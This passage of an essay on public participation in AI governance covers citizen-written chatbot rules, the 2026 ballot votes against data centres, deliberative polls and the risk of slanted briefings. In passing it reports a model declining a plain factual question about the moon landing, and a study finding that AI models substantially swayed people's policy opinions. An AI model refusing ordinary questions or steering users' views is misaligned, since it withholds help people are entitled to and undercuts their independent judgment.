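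About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on the needs of people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The two models did equally well at mathematics and language, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The public's model answered a question about whether the moon landing was faked by explaining at length why scientists believe it was real, while the other model declined to answer. The public's model was also more likely to decline to give political opinions.

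This shows that ordinary people can write workable rules for a chatbot. It is weaker evidence that the model obeyed them, because Huang and colleagues had no direct test of that. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, which involve most of the hard decisions.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the public model's performance but warns that the process is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' scores gives some protection, since neither group can outvote the other, but it doesn't protect a minority too small or scattered for the software to recognise as a group.

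Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, says that the company added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this experiment. In later research, *Chain of Alignment* (2024) has the public set the goals and experts write rules to achieve them. *C3AI* (2025) tested how well models follow their principles, which the experiment had not done, and found that they followed prohibitions better than positively worded principles. If that holds generally, the public's list was harder for a model to follow than Anthropic's. The Collective Intelligence Project has since worked with Stanford's forum on AI agents, according to its post *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*.

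### The votes on data centres

On November 3, 2026, American voters made decisions about data centres that officials mostly couldn't ignore. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states. Opponents of data centres won 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Other trackers give slightly different totals.

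Ohio had 21 of the measures, and WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists the results. Trenton voters banned data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, with 80% in favour. Grove City voters approved a rule requiring a citywide vote on any very large development, with 54.6% in favour. Piqua voters recalled three commissioners, each by at least 70%.

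Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures nationwide. It also quotes a campaign group's claim that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The group has a reason to exaggerate, but the results would be impressive even if the advantage were much smaller.

Some of the measures were only advisory, including one in New Jersey (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Most of the rest give citizens real power over what companies may build near them.

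It is less clear that they give citizens power over AI. Voters in Trenton did not decide what OpenAI trains, how it tests its models or who may use them. AI agents running in another state could still break into the computers of a company in Trenton.

The votes may not slow construction much. Projects in Ohio that already have permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. Analysts quoted in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* think that projects may move to other states. National Law Review says existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents because they will face less new competition.

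Researchers disagree about whether people who oppose data centres are objecting to AI. In a working paper listed on Stanford REAP's *Information Technology* page, Simone Paci and Emily Russell found no detectable local protest after data centre announcements made before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Since then, an announcement has raised the chance of protest in a given quarter by six percentage points. The effect was no stronger where water or power was scarce, so they conclude that the cause is the national politics of AI.

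Other evidence suggests that people oppose data centres because of their local effects. *Local Community Opposition to Data Centers Is Clear and Growing*, a study of recorded local government meetings, found that debate mostly weighed economic development against concerns such as noise and electricity bills. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* reports that opposition to a nearby data centre rose by 12 percentage points in four months of 2026, to 61%, while views of AI stayed the same. AI may have first made data centres a political issue, while electricity bills may have driven the recent rise in opposition.

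Even a vote about electricity bills gives people some leverage over AI companies. If enough towns refuse data centers, computing gets more expensive, and a company may offer concessions to get a permit. The village of Perry, Ohio, now requires developers who want tax incentives to post a bond backing their promises about jobs and tax revenue. A town could try to add conditions about safety testing, but it would struggle to check whether the company met them, and a court might find that the town had exceeded its powers.

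### Advice that nobody has to take

Unlike the ballot measures, deliberative polls can cover any question about AI but bind nobody. In *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, Meta calls public consultation "an important step" towards understanding what people expect, but doesn't commit to following the results. A company can therefore adopt only the advice it likes and still say that it listened to the public.

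Colorado shows how little influence such a poll may have. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the state's AI law, which covers software that helps make decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). Legislators narrowed the law in 2026, and the 254 citizens had no formal role in that process. Companies using such software no longer need a detailed risk management policy or a lengthy impact assessment, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). A working group that included the head of the state's Chamber of Commerce had agreed on the changes (The Sum & Substance, *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*).

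But a government can link deliberation to actual decisions if it wants to. In 2016 and 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair studied the country's constitutional ban on abortion and recommended changing it. Parliament put the question to a referendum in 2018, and 66% voted to remove the ban. Oregon has tried a smaller version, in which about two dozen randomly chosen voters study a ballot measure and write a statement for the official voters' pamphlet. A panel like that could have helped people in Trenton and Piqua, who had plenty of campaigning but no organised briefing. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) examines whether automated discussion could bring some of these benefits to many more voters.

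### Whoever writes the briefing

Organisers can sway a panel without lying, by choosing which facts to present. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) briefs survey respondents before asking for their views. In August 2025 it told them that some AI programs had broken regulations, given wrong information or treated groups unfairly. All of that is true, but an equally true list of AI's successes might have produced different answers.

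The choice of questions can matter even more. One guiding question of the forum on agents was "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?", which assumes that agents have value. The proposals about AI glasses covered how people should use them and who should decide, but not whether Meta should sell them.

At Meta's forums in 2023, 2024 and 2025, participants in all ten national samples became more positive about AI's effect on their lives. Among Americans in 2025, the share with a positive view rose from 38% to 47%. Participants may have learned that AI was more useful than they had thought, or the event may have nudged them towards that view. In the glasses forum, 20% of participants agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

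The way participants' views change during deliberation might help show whether their briefing was slanted. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deliberation that changes who agrees with whom from deliberation that moves everyone's views in parallel. A slanted briefing would probably move views in parallel, but so might an accurate one that corrected a common mistake.

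Organisers already have some protection against this. Outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for the forum on agents. A better test would be to have a company write one briefing and its critics another, then assign participants to one or the other at random. If both groups reached similar conclusions, the briefing probably didn't decide the result. Somebody other than the company should also choose the questions. Legislatures and companies also receive briefings, often from lobbyists, which the public rarely sees.

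### Local votes and a worldwide risk

A dangerous model can harm people who had no vote on it. If Piqua blocks a data centre and the company builds it in Texas, the risk to a hospital in Brazil doesn't change. A national vote has the same weakness, since voters in one country can't bind a company in another, as with Americans and Moonshot or Brazilians and OpenAI.

People in different countries may also want different things. Stanford REAP reports that Indian participants in the glasses forum slightly preferred that governments set the rules for public places, while Americans preferred to decide for themselves. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes an earlier deliberative poll in which more than 6,300 people from 32 countries discussed the metaverse, or shared virtual worlds. So people can be consulted worldwide, but no world authority exists to carry out their decisions.

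American voters don't represent Brazilians, but neither do Anthropic's directors or the Pentagon. Decisions made by American voters would still cover the three companies with the strongest models, since all three are American. Citizens could also tell their government to negotiate with other governments, as they have on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer.

### Slow citizens and fast AI

The glasses forum met in November 2025, and its report came out in June 2026. In those seven months, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and began selling a guarded version of its successor. If a panel took that long to judge each new model, the model would be out of date by the time the panel reported.

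AI can speed up part of the work. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to draft policies from points on which the public agreed. Experts and the public then revised the drafts. The researchers tested the process three times and found it could run in about two weeks.

That makes the process faster but adds to the worry about influence. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with six leading AI models and found that the models substantially influenced their opinions. In the glasses forum, more than half the participants used a chatbot to learn about the topic, though it could answer only from the briefing materials. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions aren't yet able to govern AI-assisted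 deliberation.

Citizens could decide which risks are unacceptable and what evidence a company must provide before a release, and leave inspectors to judge each model by those rules. Citizens might review the rules every year or two, or sooner after a serious accident.

How much slowness matters also depends on what happens while people are deciding. If a company may release a model unless somebody stops it, the company gets its way while the public is still deciding. But under Grove City's rule, a developer can't build until the city has voted. The same rule for AI would make companies wait, along with everyone who would benefit from the model, so it makes sense only for the few models that could do great harm.
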